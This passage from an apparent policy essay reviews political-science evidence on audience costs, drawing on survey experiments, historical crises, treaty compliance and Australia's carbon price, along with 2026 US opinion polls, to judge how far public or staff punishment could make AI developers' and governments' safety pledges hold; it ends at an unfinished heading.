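Political scientists have tried to measure the inconsistency penalty from the previous section's hypothetical calculation by showing people imaginary leaders who keep or break their word. Nearly all of this work is about presidents and military threats. The experiments show fairly consistently that people think less of a leader who goes back on a public commitment, but that a good excuse can remove most or all of the damage.

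### The empty threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reported the first direct evidence of audience costs, from experiments in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. American troops stayed home in both versions of the story, but in one the president said the United States would stay out, and in the other he threatened to intervene and then did nothing as the invasion continued.

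The president who made the empty threat scored 16 percentage points lower. Tomz also varied the attacker's type of government, motive and power, what the United States had at stake, and how far the president escalated, from verbal threats to a display or limited use of force. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew with escalation, as Fearon assumed in his model.

Of the respondents who disapproved, 72 percent objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another". The figure falls to 61 percent without those who thought him incompetent for misjudging the situation. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority cared about honesty for its own sake. This makes the result harder to apply to a company, because citizens may want other countries to see their president as resolute, but a hospital gains nothing from a resolute software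 supplier. A government that has promised its allies to restrict an AI system is closer to the president's situation.

Tomz's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of breaking a promise, because the president who broke his word had threatened a war, while the one who kept his word had promised to avoid one. Respondents who dislike threats would have rated the first president lower even if he had carried out his threat.

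### Separating the broken word from the policy

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, therefore distinguished between an inconsistency cost, the penalty for not following through on a threat, and a belligerence cost, the penalty for threatening force in the first place. To measure them, they added a third scenario, in which the president makes the threat and then sends troops.

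Their American respondents rated the president who backed down 1.36 points lower on a seven-point scale than the one who stayed out. Of this gap, 0.56 points was a belligerence cost, from dislike of the threat itself, and 0.80 was an inconsistency cost, from dislike of backing down after making it. About two-fifths of the apparent audience cost would therefore have arisen without any broken promise.

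*The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, which replicated several well-known experiments in international relations, repeated this one in seven democracies, with about 2,000 people per country in each comparison. The table gives the average difference in approval on the same seven-point scale.

| Country | Followed through, compared with stayed out | Backed down, compared with followed through | Backed down, compared with stayed out |
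|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

People in all seven countries thought less of a leader who made an empty threat than of one who stayed out. The average drop of 0.66 is about half what Kertzer and Brutger found and about a third of a standard deviation of the answers, which is a moderate effect. The samples came from online panels, but a reweighting test suggests that the penalty would disappear only in a population very different from them.

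Opinions about the threat and the war varied much more. Germans and Israelis rated a leader who threatened and fought below one who stayed out, while Indians, Nigerians and Americans rated him higher. Americans in the original study had preferred the leader who stayed out. The replication tentatively suggests that the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular since then. If so, the part of the penalty that depends on the policy can change sign within a few years, whereas respondents penalized backing down every time.

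The middle column reflects people's views on sending troops as well as the dislike of inconsistency it is usually named for. The leader who follows through sends troops and the one who backs down does not, so people who wanted troops sent are also reacting to the loss of a policy they liked. This probably explains why the figure is so large in Nigeria, where intervention was popular, and so small in Israel, where it was not. The last column compares two leaders who both kept their troops at home. It varies much less, but it also includes people's views on making threats.

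To separate these influences, an experiment needs a fourth leader, who promises to stay out and then goes in. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) added this leader in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. They recruited 2,226 Americans in summer 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and changed Tomz's scenario as little as possible. The sample was younger and better educated than the country, though results were similar in the subgroups they checked. The table shows the percentage who approved, strongly or somewhat, of how the president had handled the situation.

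| | Troops stay at home | Troops go in |
|---|---|---|
| President promised to stay out | 51 | 41 |
| President threatened to intervene | 29 | 53 |

Backing out of a threat reduced approval by 22 points (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 30), compared with staying out as promised. "Backing in", or going to war after promising not to, reduced it by 12 points (4 to 19), compared with going to war as threatened. The public therefore punished broken promises of restraint as well as empty threats.

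With four groups, a little algebra can separate the broken word from the policy. Let t be the effect on approval of making a threat, f the effect of using force, and i the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose that i is the same in both directions and that the effects simply add up. Then

t − i = 29 − 51 = −22

t + i = 53 − 41 = 12

so i = 17 and t = −5. Comparing the two presidents who promised to stay out gives f − i = 41 − 51 = −10, so f = 7. On this reading, making a threat loses a president 5 points, using force gains him 7, and breaking his word loses him 17, which is more than the other two effects combined. In this scenario, then, the audience cost in the strict sense is well above zero.

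The same numbers also fit the explanation that Levy and colleagues prefer, which is that people mind one kind of reversal more than the other. They suggest two reasons for this. Respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new when he backed in than when he backed out, so they may have been excusing him. A president who makes a threat also says what would trigger it, whereas people may take a promise to stay out as applying only for now.

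A developer that promises to pause is promising not to do something, so breaking that promise resembles backing in, which drew the smaller penalty. But an if-then commitment also states its trigger, as a threat does. If the second explanation is right and people punish more when the trigger is explicit, they would punish a developer more for breaking a promise to pause once a model can guide a novice through making a weapon than for breaking a promise to proceed carefully. Levy and colleagues did not vary the wording of the promise, so this remains a guess, though it would be easy to test.

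None of these experiments includes a leader who announces no policy. They compare the president who breaks his word with one who announced a policy and stuck to it, and who may be getting some credit for consistency. A customer deciding whether to leave a developer that broke its pledge will often compare it with a rival that never made one. If the rival gets no credit for consistency, the gap between the two companies will be smaller than the experiments suggest.

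### Who punishes

A promise matters most when support for the policy is not enough to protect it. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asks whether an audience cares more about whether a leader keeps a promise or about the policy itself. People with firm views on the policy could reasonably judge a leader by the policy alone, but a broken promise might count for more with people who have no firm view and so have less to go on. That would be encouraging for safety thresholds with broad but weak support, which have few committed defenders.

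The seven-country replication offers an indirect check because it measured how hawkish people were, or how readily they favoured military force, on a scale from 1 to 5. The least hawkish rated a leader who backed down about 0.4 points below one who followed through. Among the most hawkish, the gap was about 1.35 points. Both figures come from a straight line fitted to everyone's answers, so they are rougher at the ends of the scale. Hawks had wanted the troops sent, so much of their extra anger was presumably about the policy. If hawks correspond to firm supporters of an AI limit, those supporters would punish its abandonment over three times as heavily as opponents would.

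Doves preferred a leader who stayed out to one who fought, by about 0.46 points. More surprisingly, they rated a leader who threatened to fight and then stayed out below the one who fought, even though he had given them the outcome they preferred. The invented sum was based on the assumption that opponents of a limit would be pleased on balance to see it go. The equivalent group in this experiment was not, which suggests that a promise may retain some force even when most people dislike the policy. It would be unwise to rely on this for a medical AI system that patients badly want, because doves in a survey gain nothing personally when an imaginary war is avoided.

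The kinds of people who punish most also differ by country. Compared with a leader who had stayed out, hawks punished the empty threat more than doves did in Israel, but less than doves did in Germany.

Party loyalty seems to matter less than one might expect. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 experiment, found that punishment for backing down did not follow party lines. This helps a government make a credible promise on AI, since it implies that some of the president's own supporters would object to a reversal. However, the experiment described the reversal in neutral language. In practice, supporters would usually hear about it from their own party's politicians and media, who would explain why it was wise.

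### Why they punish

Findings differ on why people impose the penalty. Levy and colleagues asked respondents how competent the president was, how he had affected the country's reputation, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Concern about whether future threats and promises would be believed explained the most punishment for both kinds of reversal. Competence and general reputation explained less, and did so less consistently. But in an earlier experiment that Levy and colleagues built on, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that perceived competence played a large part.

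*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post by Nicholas Sambanis's co-author on a study, goes further, arguing that people care more about a leader's apparent competence than about how well he protects the nation's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence that voters punish empty threats because such threats tarnish the nation's honour, and criticises earlier scenarios for failing to separate different explanations.

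If people punish a reversal because it makes the leader look incompetent, a developer can protect itself by showing that dropping its threshold was a clever decision, or perhaps just by releasing a product that works well. Success will help less if people punish the reversal because they no longer believe the next promise. The penalty will then come mainly from people who expect to depend on further promises, such as a regulator negotiating the next agreement or an engineer deciding whether to stay, and less from customers who buy a one-year subscription.

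### What an excuse is worth

Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president changed course because he had received new information about whether the conflict was in the country's interests, and that military experts agreed with his new policy. This explanation raised approval of the president who backed out from 29 to 65 percent, 14 points above approval of the president who had stayed out all along. It raised approval of the president who backed in from 41 to 51 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 53 percent for the president who went in as threatened.

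In Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment, as Levy and colleagues report it, 39 percent approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, and 33 percent approved of one who never got involved. That difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that people reward a well-explained retreat is mixed, though the evidence that they forgive it is stronger. Both studies combined the new information with the experts' support, but Levy and colleagues tested them separately in a follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty on its own, and the new information reduced it slightly more.

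These results suggest that people treat a broken promise as a sign that something is wrong, and stop worrying once they hear a respectable explanation. The results are hard to reconcile with a public that values consistency for its own sake, because a president who cites new information has still said one thing and done another.

In practice, only part of an audience will accept an excuse. Let q be the share that does, and suppose these people respond as Levy and colleagues' respondents did. The penalty for backing out is then 22 − 36q points, which reaches zero when about 61 percent of the audience accepts the excuse. The penalty for backing in is 12 − 10q points, which falls to 2 points when everyone accepts the excuse, well within the margin of error.

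Of the excuses an AI developer could give for breaking a promise, "new evidence" is the closest to the one in these experiments and probably the best. A company could honestly report that its old test measured the wrong thing. But participants in the experiments read as fact that the president had new information and that the experts agreed. A company's customers would hear only the company's own account, perhaps followed by a former employee disputing it on television. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much the excuse would protect a company. They also suggest that embedded evaluators could do more than detect breaches. If an evaluator publicly declines to confirm the new evidence, the company loses much of its excuse.

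None of these experiments tests the excuse that rivals did not stop. If a company's promise was unconditional, this excuse should work less well than citing new evidence. Everyone knew the company had rivals when it made the promise, so a listener who cares about competence may ask why it didn't foresee the problem. A company that promised to stop only if its rivals did is in a better position, because it can argue that it never broke its word.

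A government would probably find the excuse about rivals more useful, because it can present a foreign competitor's progress as a matter of national interest. *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that saying a retreat was in America's interest reduced the punishment, even among Democrats judging Donald Trump. People who distrust a leader may therefore still accept his reasons, so an opposition party's voters may not enforce a promise. The excuse should work best among people who see AI as a contest between nations and among weak supporters of the limit, who have little reason to examine it closely, and worst among employees who joined a company because of its pledge. No experiment has tested these last predictions.

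### From an imaginary war to an AI pledge

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people judge a company or government that has dropped an AI safety pledge. The closest experiments on other subjects concern international agreements. Tomz worked on survey experiments about the Paris climate agreement, which resembles AI companies' safety frameworks in that each member sets its own goals and faces no penalty for missing them. The experiments varied whether the United States would have future commitments under the agreement and how demanding these would be, and measured the effect on Americans' support for costly climate policies. They test whether a promise may make the public more willing to accept the burdens of keeping it, which is a different mechanism from punishing a breach afterwards. This mechanism could matter more than punishment for a pause that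 delays a popular product.

Attention is probably the most serious of several difficulties in applying the military results to AI. Everyone in these experiments reads about the promise and the reversal within a few minutes. Bearce and Cook (2015) note that the theory assumes citizens can observe when a government breaks its commitments, and they describe the experimental evidence for it as somewhat mixed. If 30 percent of the public heard that a developer had broken its promise, a 12-point penalty would shrink to 3.6 points across the whole public. If half of those people also accepted the developer's excuse, the penalty would be about 2 points, too small for an ordinary opinion poll to distinguish from chance. Staff and officials pay closer attention, so the full penalty is a better guide to their reactions, although no one ran the experiments on them.

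Another difficulty is that respondents say whether they approve of how the president handled one situation, not whether they would vote for him again. Voters also weigh prices, taxes and the other candidate, just as customers weigh the quality of a product and the trouble of replacing it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about what the audience would give up if the promise were kept. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. In Levy and colleagues' results, a president who had made a threat did 24 points better by carrying it out than by backing down, but Levy and colleagues did not tell respondents how many soldiers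 died or whether the intervention succeeded. An equivalent AI survey would ask people whether they approved of a pause without mentioning that it delayed a product they were waiting for. Many would probably be less enthusiastic if they knew about the delay.

The penalty for a broken promise could be smaller or larger for technology than for military crises. A company's broken pledge does not affect national honour, which should reduce the penalty. But a dangerous AI model could harm the respondents themselves, whereas the invasion in Tomz's experiment happens to another country, so respondents have a more direct reason to care whether the model's developer can be trusted.

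A useful experiment on AI would compare a developer that releases a model after promising to pause with one that releases the same model without having promised anything. It would tell some respondents what they would have lost from a pause, give others an excuse about rivals or new evidence, and ask everyone to choose a paid service as well as state their approval. It would also need large groups. About 370 people per group, the number Levy and colleagues used, is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, but detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,600 per group.

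## Historical studies: threats, treaties and changes of government

Unlike the imaginary leaders in these experiments, real leaders can decide whether to make a promise, and they choose their words with the consequences in mind. Their voters also may not be listening. Several scholars have therefore looked for audience costs in actual crises, but most found little evidence of them.

### Looking for leaders who paid

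In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They chose the cases where these costs should be easiest to find, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They found no clear example of what would be the best evidence, a public that opposed military action and then punished its leader for threatening it and not following through.

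The Suez crisis of 1956 was a good test because the threat was explicit. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France issued a twelve-hour ultimatum demanding, among other things, that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. They bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then withdrew under American financial pressure. In September, 49 percent of British respondents had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent had supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis, and his party won a larger majority in 1959. Eden had resigned in January 1957, which Snyder and Borghard attribute to his health, although they acknowledge that some hawkish colleagues may have gently pushed him out.

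Jimmy Carter lost public support over Iran. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979, 70 percent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By March 1980, 60 percent thought Carter should have taken stronger action. He threatened military action in April, launched a failed rescue mission a week later, and did not try force again. By June, 74 percent rated his handling of the crisis negatively. He lost the election in November, though the economy also hurt him.

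The public had turned hawkish before Carter's April threat, so voters may have punished him simply because they wanted a tougher policy. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions didn't match his threats, but they note that pollsters never asked about this.

If most people opposed an AI limit, only the public's dislike of broken promises would protect it. The Suez case suggests that this dislike is weak when people are glad to see the policy dropped.

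Leaders also avoid making threats that would trap them. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. After Kennedy learned the missiles were there, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out to colleagues how little the warning had committed them to: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threats that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

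The vague promises to pause in many safety frameworks fit this pattern. Since developers usually write "may", one that accepts precise wording reveals something about its intentions, even if the wording does little to bind it.

A public statement can also change what people want. In 1959, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his government's diplomatic letters about its disputed border with China. The public, which had known nothing of the dispute, was furious with China. Some historians argue that this trapped Nehru in a confrontation that ended in war in 1962. Snyder and Borghard reply that Nehru wanted a hard line anyway, and that Indians supported it because they thought China was the aggressor and India would win. A government could similarly strengthen an AI threshold by publishing the evidence behind it, since people who become convinced of the danger will themselves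 resist a retreat. This works just as well when the evidence is wrong. Indians had heard no other assessment of their army's chances, but China defeated it within weeks.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He examined about a dozen great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. He also stressed that the mechanism works only if the adversary understands that a leader fears the public at home. Snyder and Borghard doubt that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ever understood this about Kennedy. A developer that hopes its promise to pause will persuade a foreign rival to wait has the same difficulty, because the rival must know enough about the developer's staff, customers and government to believe they would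 punish a breach.

Statistical studies had seemed more favourable to the theory, because several found that democracies did better in disputes. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) found that the datasets behind this result contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many of the recorded disputes were clashes in which nobody had demanded anything. They then used a purpose-built dataset of 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

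### Costs that nobody pays

Defenders of the theory reply that large audience costs may be the hardest to observe. Schultz (2001) explained that researchers can detect the effect of audience costs on a leader's survival only when a leader incurs them, and leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid incurring them.

The historical record could hide audience costs, because leaders who expect to be punished for a failed bluff may never bluff. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 leaders are tempted to bluff. Sixty would lose office if their bluff failed, so they say nothing. The other 40 have forgiving publics and bluff, and adversaries call 20 of the bluffs. A historian who studies those 20 cases finds that no public punished its leader and wrongly concludes that audience costs don't exist, when they deterred the 60 leaders who said nothing.

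Snyder and Borghard think this argument goes too far. They say that a penalty leaders never risk cannot make their threats more convincing, and that some leaders do fail to carry out threats, with observable consequences. Their second point is a good reason to study cases such as Suez, but those cases still come disproportionately from leaders who had little to fear.

The same problem will affect evidence about AI companies. A finding that companies rarely suffer for breaking safety pledges could mean that nobody cares, or that companies with demanding staff and customers make only pledges they are sure to keep. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know which pledges a company considered and rejected, as well as those it published.

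Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the sceptics' ambivalence about the theory but argue that tracing decisions through historical records is a much less effective test than Trachtenberg believes. Slantchev, whose model of leaders and the press was discussed earlier, replied to Trachtenberg that the theory does not say democracies are better at generating audience costs. This defence makes the theory less useful, since Fearon's conclusion about democracies was one of the main reasons people took an interest in it.

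*Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016) offers another explanation for the weak results. Audience costs help when states are unsure of each other's resolve, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to matter when the main obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to honour a settlement later. A study that mixes the two kinds of conflict could therefore miss a real effect. AI developers face both obstacles. A public promise to pause may convince a rival that the developer is sincere, but the rival may still fear that the developer will use the agreed pause to prepare for a sprint afterwards.

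*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2018) infers hidden audience costs from countries' behaviour. It estimates each country's cost by fitting a model of repeated crises to how often countries start disputes, back down, stand firm or escalate. According to its abstract, a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all affect the size of the cost. The estimates are only as good as the model, which assumes that leaders foresee the penalty and plan around it.

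### The red line in Syria

In diplomacy, a red line is an act that a state warns will bring a response. On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that the movement or use of a large quantity of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States. He said it would change his "calculus" but did not say what he would do. He had not asked Congress to support a military response.

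In June 2013, the White House concluded that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and promised more support for the rebels. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The American government estimated that the attack killed 1,429 people. Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action on 29 August. Two days later, Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would first ask Congress to authorise it.

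The Pew Research Center's polls show how public support changed as a hypothetical response became a real one.

| Dates in 2013 | What Pew asked about | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–28 April | Military action if investigators confirmed that Syria had used chemical weapons | 45% | 31% |
| 29 August – 1 September | Airstrikes in response to reports that it had | 29% | 48% |
| 4–8 September | The same | 28% | 63% |

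Some of the change between April and August may come from the wording, since "military action" can mean less than airstrikes. But the last two polls asked about the same policy a few days apart, and opposition rose by 15 points while support barely changed. Undecided people came to oppose the strikes once they were imminent.

A Senate committee approved the use of force by 10 votes to 7, but opposition grew in the House of Representatives, and neither chamber held a floor vote. On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid a strike by surrendering its chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea the same day. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and by 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the last of its roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country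 in June 2014.

Obama seems to have lost little public support at home by holding back. In mid-September, Pew found that 67 percent approved of his decision to put off the strikes and pursue diplomacy, although only 26 percent expected Syria to give up its weapons. Snyder and Borghard, writing two years earlier, would have predicted this for a public that did not want to fight. The encyclopedia article *Audience cost* summarises work by the political scientist Roseanne McManus, who did find evidence of audience costs but argues that a threat's credibility also depends on the threatener's military strength, the leader's security in office and the hawkishness of those at home who can block action. By going to Congress, Obama gave a veto to people less willing to fight than he was.

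Scholars disagree more about the damage abroad. Critics of the decision argue that it taught adversaries to doubt American warnings, and some connect it with Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005), however, had found that leaders in several major crises judged an adversary's threats by its current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. On this view, Russia acted in Crimea because it cared more about Ukraine than the United States did. But *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. Neither result settles the Syrian case, because nobody knows what Russia would have done if the United States had struck Syria.

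They also disagree about whether Obama broke his word. He never carried out the strike, but the threat of it helped remove a large chemical arsenal, which a few days of bombing would probably not have done. The removal was incomplete. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. If a developer dropped a pause in return for some other safeguard, its audiences would similarly have to decide at once whether the substitute was good enough, and might find out only years later whether they were right.

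### Treaties that bind and treaties that sort

Treaties are a closer parallel to safety thresholds than threats are, because most treaties commit a state to hold back rather than to act. States usually comply with the treaties they sign. Signing could change their behaviour, or they could just be signing treaties that require what they already intended to do.

Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for foreign goods and services. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that accepting the article made governments less likely to impose such restrictions, especially if they had only recently lifted earlier ones and wanted to rebuild their reputation. Governments were also more likely to accept the article and obey it if others in their region did. She concluded that market competition,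 more than pressure from the Fund, probably led them to comply.

Jana von Stein re-examined the same rule in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). A government that signs may differ from one that doesn't in ways no dataset records, such as how committed its finance ministry is to free trade. When she used a statistical method designed to allow for such differences, most of the treaty's effect disappeared.

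The error can be large. Suppose 90 percent of signatories comply with a rule and 50 percent of other states do. The treaty appears to raise compliance by 40 percentage points. But if 80 percent of the signatories would have complied without signing, the treaty raised their compliance by only 10 points, and the other 30 reflect which states chose to sign.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year that a treaty can do both. They criticised the assumptions in von Stein's method, and they still found an effect when they compared signatories with otherwise similar states that had not signed. Such comparisons cannot rule out unmeasured differences, so the dispute depends partly on which assumptions seem more reasonable.

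The developers that pledged in Seoul to publish safety frameworks also did so voluntarily, and some already had one. If they test their models more carefully than other companies do, the pledge may explain very little of the difference. A pledge that doesn't change companies' behavior still has some use, because customers and officials can see which companies are unwilling to sign. But it gives no protection when a signatory's interests change, which is when people most need the promise to hold. Simmons's regional finding suggests that developers may find a pledge easier to keep while their closest competitors keep it, and that one prominent breach could encourage others.

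Some governments may join a treaty because others distrust them. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, Simmons and Danner (2010) studied which states agreed to let an international court prosecute their citizens for atrocities. The states with the least to fear from the court and those with the most to fear joined most readily. In countries with few other ways to make a credible promise to avoid atrocities, joining tended to coincide with tentative steps towards peace. Simmons and Danner interpret this as governments deliberately limiting their own options, although a government already moving towards peace might also be more willing to join. By analogy, a developer with a poor safety record could gain more from admitting an outside inspector than a developer that people already trust.

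### When opponents of the limit take office

Australia's carbon price shows what can happen to a limit when a party campaigns against it and wins. In August 2010, five days before an election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. The election left her without a majority, so she needed the support of the Greens and several independents. Her government then passed a law that charged large polluters A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide from July 2012, and planned to replace the fixed price with a trading scheme in 2015.

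Public support had been broad when politicians first debated such a policy. In 2006, 68 percent of Australians polled by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, said that global warming was a serious and pressing problem that required action even at significant cost. By 2012, when the charge began, only 36 percent did. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, attacked the expense and the broken promise, and made repeal a central part of his campaign. He won the election in September 2013, and parliament repealed the carbon price the following July.

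Gillard's opponents used her broken promise against the carbon tax as well as against her. No one can say how many voters objected to the reversal and how many just disliked the tax, but the case suggests that a government should be wary of introducing an AI limit it has recently ruled out. Doing so gives people who want governments to keep their promises a reason to attack the limit.

Putting the carbon price into law delayed its repeal but didn't prevent it. Abbott lacked a majority in the Senate, which rejected his first attempt, and he succeeded only after newly elected senators took their seats. His government abolished the Climate Commission, an advisory body with no basis in statute, the day after it took office. It also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority and a public bank for clean energy, but both had been set up by acts of parliament, and the Senate refused to repeal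 those acts. If supporters of an AI limit expect to lose the next election, it may therefore be worth establishing the inspectors in a separate law from the limit, so that a new government would have to repeal both laws to remove both.

The expectation of repeal weakened the policy before it was repealed. Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo, of the Australian National University, estimated in 2014 that the carbon price had cut electricity emissions by 11 to 17 million tonnes over two years. They thought it had probably had little effect on investment in power stations, because companies doubted it would last. A power station runs for decades, so its owner has little reason to build differently because of a charge that might disappear after one election. Secure data centres and long research projects on safeguards also pay off slowly, so developers will be reluctant to fund them for a threshold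 that the next government has promised to abolish.

### When the promisor is a company

Snyder and Borghard studied threats but not promises, and nearly all the evidence in this section concerns governments. The finding about ambiguity probably applies to companies too, since executives have the same reasons as presidents to keep their options open. The finding that audiences care mostly about policy is harder to apply to companies, because voters may have strong feelings about a war but none about an AI developer's test for dangerous chemistry advice.

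The public can also see much less of what AI developers do. Newspapers reported the Suez withdrawal within hours, and Australian businesses could read about the carbon price in their electricity bills. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that even in these cases, voters learn about foreign policy blunders only if effective media reach most of the population and there is a robust opposition. Without both, leaders can abandon threats with little fear of punishment. When a developer interprets a private test result generously, reporters have no event to cover. Competitors may not act as an opposition, because they often don't know what happened and may be reluctant to draw attention to a practice they share.

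A company can also change its promise much more easily than a government can change a law. Abbott needed ten months, a public debate and the votes of senators elected at two different elections to remove the carbon price. A developer with a voluntary framework can rewrite it in an afternoon and publish the new version alongside a product launch. Outsiders may then have to compare the two versions line by line to find what changed.

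## Opinion polls: how firm public support for AI limits is

How much a developer or government risks by loosening a limit depends partly on whether the public wanted the limit. Majorities of Americans told pollsters in both 2023 and 2026 that they wanted AI development to slow down. Polls can less easily show whether people would still want a slowdown if it required sacrifices, or whether the issue would change their vote.

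### What Americans want

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast, though the share was higher among Democrats (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

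Other pollsters got similar answers from different questions. In January 2026, six in ten of the 1,005 registered voters in a Fox News (2026) poll said the use of AI was moving too fast. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, begun in late February, in which 57 percent said AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite. In May, 77 percent of voters told Fox News (2026) that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

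None of these questions describes a safety threshold. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about work or schools, and may never have thought about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In a 2023 YouGov poll that came closer to the subject, 65 percent of 1,001 voters supported making developers show that advanced models were safe before release, and 11 percent opposed it, Vox reported. That poll is too old to show what people think now, and the think tank that commissioned it, the AI Policy Institute, argues for caution and had an interest in the result.

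People agree much less about who should impose a limit. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 voters, 28 percent said the tech industry should oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the January poll, 63 percent had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. Only 27 percent of adults trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. This distrust may weaken the penalty for breaking a pledge, because people who never believed a company have little trust in it to lose.

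### When the question names a cost

Voters in the December Fox News poll had to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. This is better evidence of firm support than a question about pace alone would provide, because respondents had a respectable reason to choose speed. However, the question didn't mention that being careful might let China take the lead, so respondents could choose care and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

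CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also said that the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The two wishes are compatible only if China slows down too, or if America's lead is large enough to give some of it up.

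Americans are split over making an agreement with other countries on AI. In the May Fox News poll of 1,002 voters, 80 percent put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, but only 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. That gap is within the poll's 3-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. A Republican president who promised a joint limit would therefore be asking most of his own voters to accept something they dislike, even though they favour more caution in nearly all the polls.

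Fear of job losses is usually a reason to oppose regulation, but with AI it is mostly a reason to support a limit. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that this concern was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict it. People may find it harder to accept a delay in AI's benefits. Most respondents thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, but the pollsters didn't ask whether they would wait longer for a treatment so that a developer could finish its safeguards.

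A split-sample poll could measure this. The pollster would ask half the respondents whether a developer should pause until its safeguards are ready, and ask the other half the same question but add "even if a Chinese company releases a similar model first". Suppose support were 75 percent in the first half and 45 percent in the second. The 30-point difference would be the support lost when the question mentions a Chinese competitor. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points, so a survey the size of CBS's would be large enough. None of the polls above made this comparison. Pew's polls on Syria, where opposition grew as airstrikes became imminent, give reason to doubt that the 75 percent would hold.

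### How much it matters to voters

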